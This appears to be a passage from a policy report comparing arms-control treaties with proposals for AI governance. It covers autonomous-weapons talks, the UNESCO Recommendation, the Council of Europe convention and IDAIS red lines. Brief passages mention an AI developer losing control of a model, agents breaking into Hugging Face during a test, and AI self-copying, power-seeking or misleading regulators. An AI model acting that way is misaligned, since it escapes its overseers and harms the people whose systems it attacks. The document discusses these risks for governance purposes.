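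They returned to the subject in December 2022, when a conference set up a working group whose mandate included compliance and verification, according to EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*. By the end of the group's August 2026 session, delegates had agreed or nearly agreed on 93.5 per cent of its draft report, including almost all of the part on verification, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But that part mainly lists possible topics for future discussions, so even if members adopt it, they will still have to negotiate who may inspect what.

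Other disputes could block the report, because members must agree by consensus. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies the transfer of technology as one of the hardest. Some states want easier access to biological materials and expertise for peaceful work, while others insist on their right to withhold anything that could help a weapons programme. After the August session, members had only five working days left to finish, in December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Some delegates had privately begun to ask whether to work through the Geneva Protocol of 1925 instead.

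### Would a ban on purposes suit AI?

Like chemistry, AI has many legitimate uses, so a similar criterion is an obvious candidate for an AI treaty. States could ban using any model to develop a biological weapon while leaving the same model legal for vaccine research. The ban would cover models that do not exist yet, just as the chemical ban covered the unlisted poison in Navalny's blood.

Enforcing it would be harder, because inspectors have to infer purpose from physical evidence. A government with 100 tonnes of sarin cannot plausibly claim to be doing medical research. The evidence is weaker for biological weapons, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from one small vial. A general-purpose AI model may provide almost no evidence of purpose, since the same files can help a medical student or a poisoner. Inspectors would need records of how people had used the model, and those records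 may not exist once anyone can run a copy at home.

The criterion also does not cover accidents. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The leak would not have breached the Chemical Weapons Convention, even if it had been in force, because the company was making pesticide. Similarly, a developer that trained a model for peaceful purposes and then lost control of it would not have broken a ban on hostile purposes. Preventing loss of control would require rules on how developers build and test their systems, whatever they intend to do with them.

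### Why the results differ

Part of the difference lies in the weapons. Producing nerve agents for an army takes tonnes of unusual ingredients and corrosion-resistant equipment, and leaves traces that chemists can find years later. A factory can grow anthrax in the same kind of tank that it uses for vaccines, then sterilise the tank within hours. Inspectors can still detect biological programmes if they have broad enough powers. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors in Iraq found that the country had imported about 39 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made biological weapons. However, the Security Council had imposed those inspections on a defeated country, and few governments would volunteer for them.

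Military value also mattered. By the late 1980s NATO and Soviet troops had masks and protective suits, which made gas less useful on a European battlefield, and both sides had nuclear weapons, so they lost relatively little by giving up gas. Assad was fighting rebels and attacking civilians who had no masks, and he kept using it. The Soviet Union apparently disagreed with Nixon about the military value of germ weapons, which may explain why it cheated on a treaty that the United States kept.

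Chemical companies supported inspections, while drug companies mostly resisted them. The chemical industry had helped to design the procedures and tested them at its own plants before governments signed the convention. It also had a financial reason to want its government to join. From 2000, members could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, and American manufacturers warned the Senate in 1997 that staying out would cost them hundreds of millions of dollars in exports. Drug companies feared that a visitor could steal a valuable secret by taking a single sample of a microbe, and the draft biological protocol offered them little in return.

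The end of the Cold War made the chemical treaty possible. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev's government accepted challenge inspections without a right of refusal, which earlier Soviet leaders would not have considered. But better relations with Moscow were not enough to secure the biological protocol, which failed ten years after the Soviet Union collapsed because the United States opposed it.

The inspectors' own effect is therefore hard to isolate. They verified that governments destroyed the weapons they had declared, and they gave honest governments a way to prove they had done so. Their record against hidden weapons is much weaker, as Syria shows, though nobody knows how many governments chose not to cheat for fear of being caught.

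The effect of the voting rules is easier to trace. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention try to reach consensus but can vote if that fails, which allowed a two-thirds majority to create the attribution team in 2018 over Russia's objections. Members of the biological treaty still make such decisions by consensus.

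## The talks on autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

The talks on autonomous weapons are the most direct attempt so far to extend the laws of war to AI through negotiation. Since 2014 governments have met in Geneva to discuss weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human approval. They have agreed on a description of these weapons and some principles for their use, but not on whether the principles should become binding law.

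Autonomous weapons do not have to use AI. An anti-personnel mine selects its victim crudely, by exploding under whoever steps on it. AI allows much more sophisticated weapons, such as a drone that searches a town for anything its software classifies as a military vehicle. It can also make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out.

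The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980, whose detailed rules are in separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. A state must accept at least two protocols when it joins. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want to add another protocol, which would need the consent of all 128 members.

### The ban on blinding lasers

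By the early 1990s several armies were developing lasers that could permanently blind enemy soldiers. Sweden and the Red Cross campaigned for a ban, and the United States dropped its opposition in 1995. That October the members adopted a protocol by consensus. More than 100 states have joined it, including the United States, Russia and China, and no army appears to have used blinding lasers regularly since.

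The protocol covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies gave up a weapon that few of them relied on, and they can still use their everyday lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or disable sensors, even if one of these accidentally blinds someone. The convention has no inspectors, but an army that blinded large numbers of soldiers could hardly have hidden it.

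Negotiators defined autonomous weapons by what a system "is capable of", according to the chair of the expert talks in a United Nations transcript from September 2026. They had considered narrower definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function, but did not adopt them. Those definitions would have let an army exempt a drone with an autonomous mode by declaring that it was designed for remote control. But a definition based on capability also covers weapons that navies have used for decades, such as guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. Few governments would ban everything it covers, so most proposals would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the others.

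### Twelve years of meetings

The talks began with three informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, before a formal expert group took over. In its *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2014), the United States suggested focusing on how states review new weapons and hoped to agree on a list of best practices by 2016.

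By December 2021, when the members held their five-yearly review conference, 40 countries had called for new law on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The campaign group mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing negotiations. The United States offered to discuss a code of conduct, but this received little support, and the members agreed only to ten more days of talks in 2022.

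In 2023 the members asked the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be a treaty or a declaration, so supporters and opponents of binding rules could both accept the task. The Dutch government's briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* called the mandate a "carefully crafted formula".

The group met for 30 days over three years and worked from a draft that the chair kept revising. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 states declared the draft a good enough basis for negotiations in September 2025. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, a group of African states joined them in March 2026, bringing the number above 70. By September it had reached 76, including 70 of the convention's 128 members, which would have been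 enough to begin negotiations if the convention used majority voting.

Instead the group needed a report that every member would accept. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes how Russia, the United States and others weakened the text in the final session. They secured the removal of references to weapons design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. According to RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, the Russian and American delegations spent about 15 hours on amendments and removed a requirement that a person check AI-selected targets before a strike.

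The group adopted the remaining text by consensus on 4 September 2026. It affirms that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, that complying with those laws requires human control and judgment, and that someone remains responsible for what the weapons do.

### What the governments want

The Red Cross proposes banning autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict, such as those whose software keeps learning after deployment, and autonomous weapons that target people directly. It would restrict the rest, for instance by limiting where, for how long and against what kinds of object an army could use them.

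The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) supports the first ban because users probably will not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. A commander who does not know this can hardly judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. The second ban would apply whether or not software can recognise a soldier who is trying to surrender. It would clearly outlaw a drone swarm sent to kill everyone who speaks a certain language, but it would not protect the crew of a tank, because the weapon's target would be the tank.

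The United States holds that existing law is enough. Under that law, an army that bombs a crowded market is responsible whether a pilot or a computer chose the target, and a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians is already illegal where both are present. American diplomats have also argued that autonomy could make attacks more accurate. In an earlier statement, archived with Wood's *Remarks at UNGA Thematic Discussion on Other Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the United States insisted on separating ethical considerations from legal requirements. Before the November 2026 conference, it proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU.

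The United States is right that existing law already covers these weapons. But that law judges commanders by what they could reasonably have foreseen, so they have an excuse when software behaves unpredictably. A specific ban would remove that excuse by making any use of the weapon an offence.

Russia also considers existing law sufficient. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate said he saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions, and that autonomous weapons had big advantages, including for compliance with the laws of war (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). He accepted that human control was important, but wanted each state to decide what form it should take.

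China supports new rules in principle. Human Rights Watch counted it among the 40 countries that wanted new law in 2021, but China wanted to ban only the use of autonomous weapons, which would leave it free to develop and produce them. It also defines these weapons very narrowly. In a 2018 position paper, China described them as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon with a working off switch would therefore fall outside the ban. Few armies would want a weapon they could not stop, so China would give up very little. At the meeting in September 2026, its delegate supported the continued development of rules and asked for a mandate that every member could accept.

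Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. Austria's delegate told the same meeting that another round of discussion would settle nothing, and that members should write a protocol "to draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable". Reports conflict on France and Germany. WGCU listed both among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays Guardian reporting, put them among the military powers that opposed a binding law, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey.

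### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgment"

Almost every government says people must keep some control over autonomous weapons, but they disagree about how much. The wording changed during the talks.

A hypothetical drone circles over an area for two hours and attacks any vehicle its software classifies as a tank. Whether an army may use it could depend on which of the main phrases is applied.

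| Wording | Where it comes from | When an army could use the drone |
|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful human control" | Campaigners, from 2013 | If the operator can predict what it will attack and can stop it |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | A US military directive of 2012 | If commanders judged it reliable before launch, even if nobody approved each strike |
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | The chair's drafts | Perhaps over an empty desert, but probably not over a town |
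| "Control and human judgment" | The expert group's final text, 2026 | Wherever existing law allows it, as each government reads that law |

These readings are approximate because negotiators never agreed on an exact meaning for any of the phrases. In early 2026 one delegation still wanted to ban weapons that did not allow for either "meaningful human control" or the chair's version, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

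The United States and Austria had already argued over whether a term for human control would create a new legal concept. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Austria said the term was close to existing law, which already links control to predictability. Austria added that states are free to create new concepts for new technology, as they had in the treaty banning cluster munitions.

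On the last day of the expert talks, Turkey's delegate explained why the Turkish government could accept the final phrase, "control and human judgment". In Turkey's view, the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control at every stage of an attack. The delegate also said that "must" in the text only described obligations a state already had. On that reading, the talks did not change whether the drone in the example is legal.

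The UN covenant on civil and political rights won wider support by using vague wording on changing one's religion, which governments then read in opposite ways. The word "control" has the same problem. Sunstein's method of agreement lets states leave out their reasons for a rule, but here they left out what the rule requires. A military lawyer could not use the phrase to decide whether to approve the drone.

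### The conference of November 2026

In October 2026, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted for a resolution calling for negotiations. The New Arab's *Guterres urges legally binding restrictions on 'killer robots' and autonomous weapons* reports 163 votes in favour, 5 against and 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. A December 2024 resolution that set up UN meetings on the subject had passed by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (2025). Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed that resolution.

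Such resolutions are not binding. The Red Cross described the October text as a call to negotiate "an instrument", which need not be a treaty. This may be one reason more states voted for it than backed binding rules in Geneva a month later. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the Geneva count at the midpoint of the Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November.

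Russia relied on procedural objections as well as the consensus rule. At the preparatory meeting in September, it demanded that campaign groups speak only on their own specialities and not accuse member states, as another United Nations transcript shows. In November, its objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was acting in bad faith, while the American delegation was looking for a text that everyone could accept. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president over the exclusion of several states outside the convention.

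The president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told reporters that the conference had replaced "negotiate" in the mandate with "develop" after some delegations objected, according to Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) gives the English term as "elaborate". Diplomats treat negotiating as a step towards a treaty, but a government can elaborate a text without accepting that it will ever become law.

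The conference ended on 21 November. The expert group now has two years to write an instrument by consensus. It must also recommend the instrument's legal form, which Anews reports could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained that states had only agreed to keep talking while the weapons "enable atrocities".

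The new mandate is a small advance because the group must now write an instrument, where previously it had to list elements of a possible one. But any member can still block the text, its legal form or both in 2028.

### Leaving the forum, as with landmines

Some observers and former military officers want states to consider a process outside the convention, where Russia and the United States would have no veto. The usual model is the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. In October 1996 the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a treaty that had yet to be negotiated. They wrote it in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for an exception for the mines defending South Korea, failed to get it, and stayed out. In December, 122 states signed.

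More than 160 states eventually joined. Those that stayed out include the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and both Koreas, and many of them now oppose or resist binding rules on autonomous weapons.

Members of the mine ban have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded deaths and injuries from mines and other explosive remnants of war fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013, though some of the fall was due to clearance funding and the end of several wars. The ban also influenced some states that had not joined. Open trade in the mines almost stopped, and the United States gave up most uses of them for a time. This restraint weakened after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia laid enormous numbers of mines there, and in November 2024 President Biden agreed to supply American ones to the Ukrainians.

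Five countries that border Russia then left the treaty. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February 2026. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would probably attract many of the states that joined the mine ban treaty, but not the major powers that stayed out of it. Russia has called discussion in other forums counterproductive, and the United States said in 2025 that the existing expert group was the best place for the work. The treaty could still restrain arms companies in member states and make the weapons less respectable elsewhere. But shaming countries that break its rules would be harder than it was with mines, which are evidence in themselves, because the wreck of a drone may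 not show whether a person approved its last attack.

States that left the talks could at least negotiate a treaty quickly. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said in Geneva that governments can agree a treaty in 15 months. Governments signed the landmine ban 14 months after Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited them to negotiate it.

### Values, interests or distrust?

Differences in values explain little of the stalemate. The five states that voted against the October resolution include Israel, the United States and North Korea, which share few political beliefs. Even Russia accepts that people should control autonomous weapons. Governments can also reject a text whose aim they support. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2025 all three voted against a resolution demanding human control over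 nuclear command systems that use AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. They may have objected to other parts of the text, or to other states supervising their nuclear forces.

States' interests fit the pattern better. Most of the opponents are developing these weapons. A drone that chooses its own target can carry on when an enemy jams the radio link that a remotely piloted drone needs. Antena 3 lists Ukraine among the states that supported or were open to a new protocol, even though Ukraine depends on drones. However, it would also benefit from limits on Russian drones. China gives up little by offering its support while its definition of autonomous weapons remains so narrow.

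Distrust would make a treaty harder to enforce. A software update could turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one without changing how it looks, so inspectors would need to examine the code. But Turkey has insisted that even the non-binding text must not require states to share source code or training data. The November conference broke down before members had seriously discussed verification, because Russia and the United States refused to commit to binding rules.

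The United States wants autonomous weapons partly because it expects Russia and China to have them. A ban that everyone could verify might remove that reason, but the weapons would still be useful against an enemy that had none, because they let an army attack without risking its own soldiers. Even perfect inspections would therefore not be enough to make the main military powers give them up.

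## The UNESCO Recommendation and the Council of Europe convention on AI

The talks on autonomous weapons have not yet produced a treaty, but governments have adopted two texts that apply human rights to AI more generally. In November 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, adopted a non-binding recommendation. In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union (EU), adopted a binding treaty. By late October 2026 only the EU had ratified it.

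### What UNESCO's members accepted

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) covers every stage of an AI system, from research to retirement. States can apply it on a "voluntary" basis, according to Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021).

Governments differ sharply on some of the practices the Recommendation covers. Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* quotes the clause that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring means rating people on their general behaviour and treating them better or worse as a result. The Recommendation also advises that people should generally not hand life-and-death decisions to AI systems, and that a person should make the final decision when the effects may be irreversible.

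China accepted this text although it has a social-credit system and watches its population closely. The lack of definitions for social scoring and mass surveillance in the Recommendation made that easier. Chinese officials can answer that social credit consists largely of blacklists of people and companies that broke rules or ignored court orders, with no AI-generated score for each citizen. Any government can call its own surveillance targeted rather than mass. Gabriela Ramos, the UNESCO official who led the work, called such technologies invasive but did not name any country that used them, according to South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*.

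The phrase "as a rule" in the clause on life and death similarly allows exceptions without listing them. Russia and India accepted the clause in Paris only weeks before they helped block negotiations on autonomous weapons in Geneva. They had little reason to see a contradiction, because the clause did not require them to change any weapon.

In *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch welcomed the Recommendation's language on mass surveillance, which it found missing from the EU's draft AI law. The final law, the AI Act of 2024, bans social scoring and imposes fines for violations. However, the European Commission had proposed a ban on social scoring by public authorities in April 2021, seven months before the Recommendation, so UNESCO deserves little credit for the ban.

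### What the readiness assessments have changed

UNESCO members asked for help applying the Recommendation, and UNESCO staff developed a "readiness assessment", a long questionnaire about a country's laws, institutions, skills and technology. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, value it as a way for governments to find gaps in their institutions.

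The gaps are often basic. OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) reports that Cambodia had no finished national AI strategy and that its institutions were fragmented. Namibia lacked laws on how the state buys AI and was still preparing its strategy, according to the Namibian Broadcasting Corporation. India, which has a much larger AI industry, presented its own assessment at an international AI summit in New Delhi in 2026 (CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment* (2026)).

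Such reports can lead to new policy, as in Chile, which drew on its assessment when it revised its national AI policy in 2024. But the reports mostly measure whether a government has the laws and staff to manage AI, and a government could improve on both while continuing mass surveillance. There is no well-known case of a government ending a surveillance or scoring programme because of the Recommendation.

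The United States did not vote for the Recommendation, because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018. It rejoined in July 2023. Two years later the Trump administration announced that the country would leave again at the end of December 2026, complaining that UNESCO promoted divisive social and cultural causes and had admitted Palestine as a member. Leaving does not change the country's legal duties, since the Recommendation created none, but it removes the country with the most advanced AI companies from the follow-up work.

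### Which companies the convention covers

The full name of the Council of Europe's treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Eleven non-member states helped negotiate it, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. China did not take part, and the Council of Europe had expelled Russia in 2022 over its invasion of Ukraine.

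The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. If a city hires a firm to sort welfare applications with AI, the state must make sure the firm's system respects the applicants' rights.

For all other companies, Article 3 obliges a state to "address risks and impacts" but lets it choose the method. The state can apply the convention's main principles and duties to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) explains that these measures may be voluntary and need not include new legislation.

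The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists three declarations, as of 23 October 2026, on how the convention will cover companies. Norway will apply the main duties to them. Ukraine chose other measures, which it did not specify. The EU will apply the duties through the AI Act to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in its territory. The convention forbids almost all reservations, but letting members choose how to cover companies has much the same effect as a reservation, because two members can owe different duties for the same product.

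### Security, research and defence

Article 3 also contains three exemptions.

| Exemption | Effect | What stays covered |
|---|---|---|
| National security | A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its security interests | Ordinary police work, and other uses of the same system |
| Research and development | The convention does not apply to systems not yet available for use | Tests that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and the system once it is available |
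| National defence | The convention does not apply at all | Nothing under this treaty |

The drafters took the wording on defence from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's work. They could have written a narrower exemption for national security. A security agency must still respect other human-rights treaties, but its government need not assess the agency's AI systems under this convention.

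### Risk assessments, complaints and meetings

Article 16 of the convention requires each member to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must include testing before first use and after major changes, but only "where appropriate". The drafters suggest that testing may involve giving independent auditors access to a system.

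Each member must also consider banning or suspending uses of AI that it finds incompatible with human rights, and it makes that judgement alone. The binding convention therefore does not itself prohibit social scoring or any other specific use, while UNESCO's voluntary text does name practices to avoid. The UN human-rights chief and others have called for common red lines.

Under Article 14 of the Council of Europe convention, people whose rights an AI system has violated must have an effective remedy. Suppose a bank's software rejects a woman's loan application because of her ethnic origin. Where the convention applies to the bank, she should be able to get enough information to contest the decision, and to complain to an authority. These duties cover only systems that significantly affect human rights, and each state decides what counts as significant.

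Article 15 adds procedural safeguards, such as telling people when they are dealing with a machine. The Council of Europe suggests, in commentary that does not bind states, that human oversight should, where appropriate, include limits the system cannot override. This is the closest the drafters come to addressing loss of control, but they were discussing systems that make or inform decisions about people's rights.

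Each country that joins the Council of Europe convention must give one or more independent national bodies the power and resources to check compliance. It must also report on its own conduct within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The reports go to a Conference of the Parties, a meeting of member governments that can help settle disputes and recommend how to interpret the convention. Its recommendations are not binding, and it has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone. Governments would be reviewing each other at the Conference, whereas the Committee against Torture, which also cannot enforce its findings, is at least made up of independent experts.

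### How the scope narrowed

An early draft of the treaty, from January 2023, covered both public bodies and companies. The United States and several of its allies wanted the treaty to bind only public bodies unless a state chose to go further. The United States had no general federal law on AI, so a promise to regulate companies would have depended on Congress. The European Commission wanted companies included, as they would be under the AI Act, and Article 3 was the compromise. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, also traces the treatment of public and private bodies to the setting in which states negotiated the treaty.

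Sixty-eight representatives of campaign groups and industry had observer status. But in early 2023 the committee moved the drafting into a group open only to governments. The United States had requested the change because it did not want to reveal its negotiating positions. Many campaign groups later signed an open letter against exempting companies and national security.

Some of the strongest criticism came from inside the Council of Europe. Its Parliamentary Assembly, whose members sit in national parliaments, had always wanted the treaty to cover private companies. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Assembly proposed tighter limits on the national-security exemption. The Assembly also urged member states to apply the convention fully to companies when they ratified it.

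The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, asked in 2022 for a ban on uses such as social scoring. In March 2024 it warned that the convention's general and largely declaratory provisions would lead states to apply it differently. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law calling the duties "overbroad and fraught with caveats". Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) describes the unclear duties as especially risky because private companies develop and deploy so much AI.

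The drafters reply that every member has a binding duty to deal with risks from companies, though each can choose how. They expect states that begin with other measures to do more as their regulation develops. They also point out that most human-rights duties already exist in other treaties, and that this convention only helps states apply them to AI.

That reply is reasonable for Norway and the EU, which have said they will apply the duties to companies. It is weaker for a government that would rather not regulate its companies, because the companies' existing voluntary promises might count as appropriate measures. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, praises the convention's flexible principles but expects the exemptions for security and most private activity to limit its effect.

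### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024. By 23 October 2026, the EU and 20 states, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, had signed it. The European Parliament approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026.

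To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification would count only towards the five. Its 27 countries have left the matter to the EU and have not signed separately. If that continues, the three must come from the Council's other 19 members, of which 15 have signed. Because of a waiting period, even if the fifth ratification came on 15 December 2026, the convention would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

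Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) gives two reasons for the delay. Ratification can require a parliamentary vote and changes to national law, and governments may be wary of a Conference of the Parties gradually developing shared expectations. The article also cites the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's term "expressive hard law" for a treaty that is binding in form but so far serves mainly to express support. Governments gain some reputation by signing, while the burdens come later. Signatories must still avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, but the broad wording makes a breach hard to prove.

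### Many members or binding rules

So far, international texts on AI have had either wide membership or binding force. UNESCO's members could accept fairly strong language because it did not bind them. The Council of Europe's negotiators wrote binding duties for a smaller group of states, and softened them to get the United States to sign. The United States signed the convention but has not ratified it.

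The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* argues that the treaty's exemptions make a binding UN treaty on AI look doubtful. It likens the problem to that of the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. If a group of mostly democratic governments needed so many exemptions, a forum that included China and Russia would probably need more.

A treaty can have both broad membership and binding force, however. The Chemical Weapons Convention binds nearly every state, but it offered trade benefits and banned a weapon that the major armies had come to value less. An AI treaty would have to offer comparable incentives to governments that value frontier models more each year.

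Membership of the AI convention also depends partly on values. Its preamble refers to extending cooperation to states that "share the same values". A country that did not help negotiate the convention, such as China, can join only after it enters into force and only if all existing parties agree to invite that country. This is nearly the opposite of Chang's method in 1948, which kept each side's philosophy out of the text. Once the United States leaves UNESCO, neither the Recommendation nor the convention will have both American and Chinese support.

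### A dangerous model that stays inside the company

Suppose a company trains a model that can design viruses and break into computer networks. Its engineers use the model every day to help build a successor, but the company does not sell the model or let outsiders use it.

UNESCO's Recommendation covers research as well as products, so it applies to this model. The company should assess the risks, keep the model safe and secure, and make sure people remain responsible for what it does. Its government should set up a way to assess such systems. Neither would break the law by ignoring this advice.

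The convention would impose duties on the company's state, not directly on the company, and only once the state had ratified the treaty and it was in force. A government that had made Norway's choice would need rules on risk management for companies, while one that had made Ukraine's could rely on other measures, perhaps a voluntary code.

Either government might argue that the model is exempt as research because the company has not made it available for use. The convention does not define "made available for use", and one could answer that a model used by hundreds of employees is available even if customers cannot buy it. The convention also covers research tests that could interfere with human rights, which might include tests like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But a company that wrongly believed its test environment was secure could say beforehand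 that its tests posed no such danger.

The EU's chosen method leaves a similar gap. The recitals of the AI Act, which explain its purpose, suggest that its rules for general-purpose models do not cover a model used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers could dispute whether using a model to build its successor meets those conditions. If the company were doing this work for an army, the convention would not apply, because it exempts national defence.

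Remedies would come too late. People outside the company might not know that the model exists, and a person can complain about a violation only after suffering one. The state's first report to the Conference of the Parties could arrive two years after the state joined, and the company might have trained several more models by then.

### Discrimination, privacy and democracy

Both texts mainly address ways AI can wrong people without causing a catastrophe. The examples in the Council of Europe's commentary include welfare benefits, credit, recruitment, asylum and policing. Neither sets a capability threshold, requires testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, or specifies how companies should protect a model's files from theft.

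A willing government could still use the convention against catastrophic risks. Mass death would violate the right to life, and Article 16 requires states to consider how severe and likely an impact is, so a parliament could cite the convention in support of compulsory tests for frontier models. But a government that required only checks for biased hiring software could plausibly claim to have done enough, and the Conference of the Parties could not overrule it.

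States could add more specific duties, since the convention's preamble allows for further instruments. A protocol on frontier models could define dangerous abilities and require outside testers to look for them, even in models that companies use only internally. Such a protocol could not cover military AI unless the Council of Europe changed its statute.

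## Red lines for AI: which minimal standards most nations could accept

The UNESCO Recommendation and the Council of Europe convention cover a very wide range of AI uses, mostly in general terms. Many scientists and campaigners want governments to begin instead with red lines, minimal standards that each flatly prohibit one use or behaviour of AI, such as letting a computer decide to launch nuclear weapons.

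### What Chinese and Western scientists proposed

One of the most influential lists comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in 2023. At the first meeting the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that developers who cannot show in advance that their systems are safe "cannot build or deploy" them, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. In March 2024 the group met in Beijing and proposed five red lines, which IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out:

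- An AI system must not be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help.
- It must not act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- It must not substantially improve anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
- It must not be able to carry out cyber-attacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm.
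- It must not be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The lines on self-copying, cyber-attacks and deception concern what a system is able to do. A system that could copy itself would break the rule even if it had never done so, so regulators would have to test for the ability before anything went wrong. Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" also leave room for dispute. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, the company could have argued that the damage was not serious enough to cross the line on cyber-attacks.

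To enforce the lines, IDAIS wanted governments to register models and training runs above a certain size or ability. Countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. A similar threat helped persuade American chemical companies to support the Chemical Weapons Convention. The threat would put less pressure on the United States and China, because they are two of the largest markets themselves. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from Venice, added incident reporting and asked developers to show their own governments that their systems would not cross the lines.

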